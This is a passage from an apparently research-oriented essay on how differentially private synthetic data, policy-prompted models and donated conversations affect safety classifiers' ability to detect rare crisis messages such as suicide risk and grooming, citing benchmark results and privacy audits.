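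Google has used the method to train a safety classifier that checks the replies of a language model on mobile phones. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024), in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, explain that the company trained the classifier on a private synthetic version of its unsafe content. They say synthetic data also let the team filter and mix the examples by hand. They give no $\varepsilon$, accuracy or recall by category for the classifier, so the figures in the table are the best available guide to the method. But the film and business reviews are divided equally between positive and negative, which makes them a poor guide to rare harms.

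Other methods do not change the generator's parameters. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) puts private texts in the prompt and applies differential privacy to the choice of each next token. This produced thousands of examples, whereas earlier versions produced fewer than ten. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (Nagesh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds prompts from privately sampled key phrases, for hospitals that may not show their records to an outside model. Aug-PE, from *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024), needs only ordinary access to a commercial model. The model writes candidate texts, each private text counts as a vote for the candidates most like it, and the method adds noise to the votes. A crisis that only one patient described would give its nearest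 candidate a single vote, which the noise could easily hide.

### Rare cases in the generator

Differential privacy imposes the same limit whether a classifier is trained on private synthetic text or trained privately on the original text. At $\varepsilon = 1$, neither approach can reliably teach a classifier to recognize an unfamiliar kind of crisis from a handful of examples. A generator can also distort how common each category is.

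Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three private generators on tables of records and images of digits. One of them, PrivBayes, made rare classes larger and common ones smaller, which they call a Robin Hood effect. PrivBayes adds noise to counts and replaces any negative result with zero, so small counts tend to go up. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each count, a category with no real records would end up with five on average. Another generator, PATE-GAN, made rare classes smaller and common ones larger, a Matthew effect. When the digit 8 was a tenth as common as the most common digit, PATE-GAN produced no 8s.

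PATE-GAN failed to produce 8s even without privacy noise, so privacy was not the cause. Still, classifiers trained on the artificial data generally lost more accuracy, or lost it less predictably, on small groups, whether the generator had inflated or shrunk those groups. An inflated class can contain many records but little real information. PrivBayes had one success, on shopping records with 20 classes of very unequal size, where classifiers trained on its output had much better recall than classifiers trained privately on the real records.

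Google's method avoids both effects for labelled categories because the team chooses how many texts to request with each label, such as 10,000 suicidal messages. But the method needs labels, and *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) points out that labels for private text are often missing or too sensitive to collect. The team also can't request an unusual kind of suicidal message that has no label of its own. If the generator writes 10,000 versions of the usual kinds, the category will look well covered even though the unusual kinds are missing.

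Results on specialist text suggest that generators do lose a lot of the information a classifier needs. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on nine medical, financial and legal datasets, including one of about 10,000 passages from cancer research labelled with ten biological processes. A classifier trained on the real passages had an F1 of 71.7. The score fell to 48.2 when the classifier was trained on artificial passages from a generator fine-tuned without privacy, and to 11.6 when the generator was fine-tuned at $\varepsilon = 4$. Always picking the most common label would score 9.1. Google's test used only 25,000 film reviews, so the size of the dataset probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Film reviews are common on the web, and *SynBench* found that quality fell as the private text became less like the generator's pretraining data.

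About two fifths of the loss on the cancer passages occurred before any noise was added. A team whose private generator performs badly should therefore test the same generator without privacy before attributing the problem to $\varepsilon$. The F1 score on the cancer passages weights every label decision equally, so common labels dominate it and the loss on rare labels could be larger.

Private generators also produce shorter and less varied text. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) found that texts from models tuned under strict privacy were at least 77% shorter and at least 10% less varied. In *SynthTextEval*, Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) found that artificial European court cases were about half as long as the originals and had half as many different words, though the settings affect length. Shorter texts have less room for signs of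 danger that build up over a conversation. For hospital notes, Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained on artificial text were more accurate and fairer when the text was generated without privacy than when it was generated at $\varepsilon = 8$. They used only the ten most frequent diagnosis codes, so they did not test rare diagnoses.

People with unusual stories may also get less protection in practice. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested whether an attacker could tell from the artificial text, alone or with some extra information, that a particular record was in the private data. They compared randomly chosen records with outliers and with records that had rare labels. Without privacy protection, the best attack identified 34 to 61% of the high-risk records at a false-positive rate below 5%.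 With protection, it identified at most about 18%. All groups were better protected, but the random records benefited more, and a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage. A rare crisis could thus leave too little trace in the artificial text to train a classifier but still enough to expose the patient.

The records that leaked most differed from one generator to another, and no feature of the records predicted which they would be, so a team can't protect the exposed patients by removing their records beforehand. The 2025 benchmark also found more leakage than the stated $\varepsilon$ should permit, possibly because some of the "private" texts were already in the generators' pretraining data.

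Testing whether a generator still reproduces rare cases requires real examples of them that were held out of its training. For each example, clinicians could look for a synthetic text that describes the same kind of danger. Repeating the test with a generator trained without privacy noise would show which kinds of danger were lost because of the noise and which the generator could not have written anyway.

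### Classifying from a policy alone

A team can also do without training examples and give a general language model the written policy along with each message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from 2025, works this way. The team does not train the model on patients' conversations, so there is no new training set for an attacker to probe.

With this approach, an expert can turn a single case into a rule. Private training can't do this, because at $\varepsilon = 1$ a single example barely helps a classifier flag a kind of message it would otherwise miss. For example, a clinician who reads about a patient who gave away their dog and finally slept well can write a policy rule about sudden calm after giving away something loved, and the model can apply it the same day. The policy then carries information from that patient's message, with no formal limit on how much, so the clinician has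 to leave out whatever might identify the patient.

So far, prompted models seem weaker at the strict false-alarm limits that matter most for a service that scans everything. Ovalle and colleagues found that the prompted model caught far fewer harmful requests than their trained classifier at the strictest limit they compared. Anthropic tried prompted classifiers for weapons before settling on trained ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that training lets them fix weaknesses as attackers find them, and that a specialised model needs less computing power.

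The policy can leave out a harm, and the model may know little about harms that public text rarely describes. A test on real cases at a low false-positive rate would reveal both problems, but it wouldn't show which one caused a miss. If the model still misses a case after someone adds a rule describing it, the model is probably the problem.

### Donated conversations

Some people will share real conversations if a developer asks. WildChat is a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues used it when setting their classifiers' thresholds, to measure how often the classifiers flagged ordinary requests.

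Asking patients to donate their crisis conversations afterwards answers the main objection to giving the rarest messages a larger $\varepsilon$, and so weaker privacy, which is that patients could not have agreed to it when they wrote. Donors can reread the conversation, understand the risk and decide. The classifier can then learn from it with little or no noise. Membership inference would still work against donors, and a conversation about an abusive partner also exposes the partner, who did not consent.

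Donors are unlikely to be typical of the people harmed. People who died cannot donate. Someone who is still delusional cannot give meaningful consent, and neither can a child who still trusts the adult grooming them. The most severe cases are therefore the most likely to be missing. Experts can write examples to fill the gaps, but those are again simulated data.

The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough measure of what a collection of conversations lacks. If $N_1$ of its $N$ conversations are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next conversation will be of a new kind is about $N_1/N$. For example, if clinicians sort 200 donated conversations by kind of crisis and 30 are the only ones of their kind, the next donation has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. The estimate applies only to people who donate. To learn about everyone else, the clinicians would have to take a random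 sample of real crises from the service and count how many have no match among the donations.

Donated cases could also be combined with private training on ordinary traffic. The grooming study by Chehbouni and colleagues came close to this design. Their classifier started from 20 shared examples that they treated as public, and private training on mostly harmless chats then removed most of its false alarms. Noise does little damage to what a classifier learns from harmless chats because they are so plentiful, and donors could supply the rare cases that noise would hide. However, recall fell by 12 points in the study, and only a comparison at equal false-positive rates would show whether the classifier had become worse at detecting some kinds of grooming or just less likely to flag chats in general.
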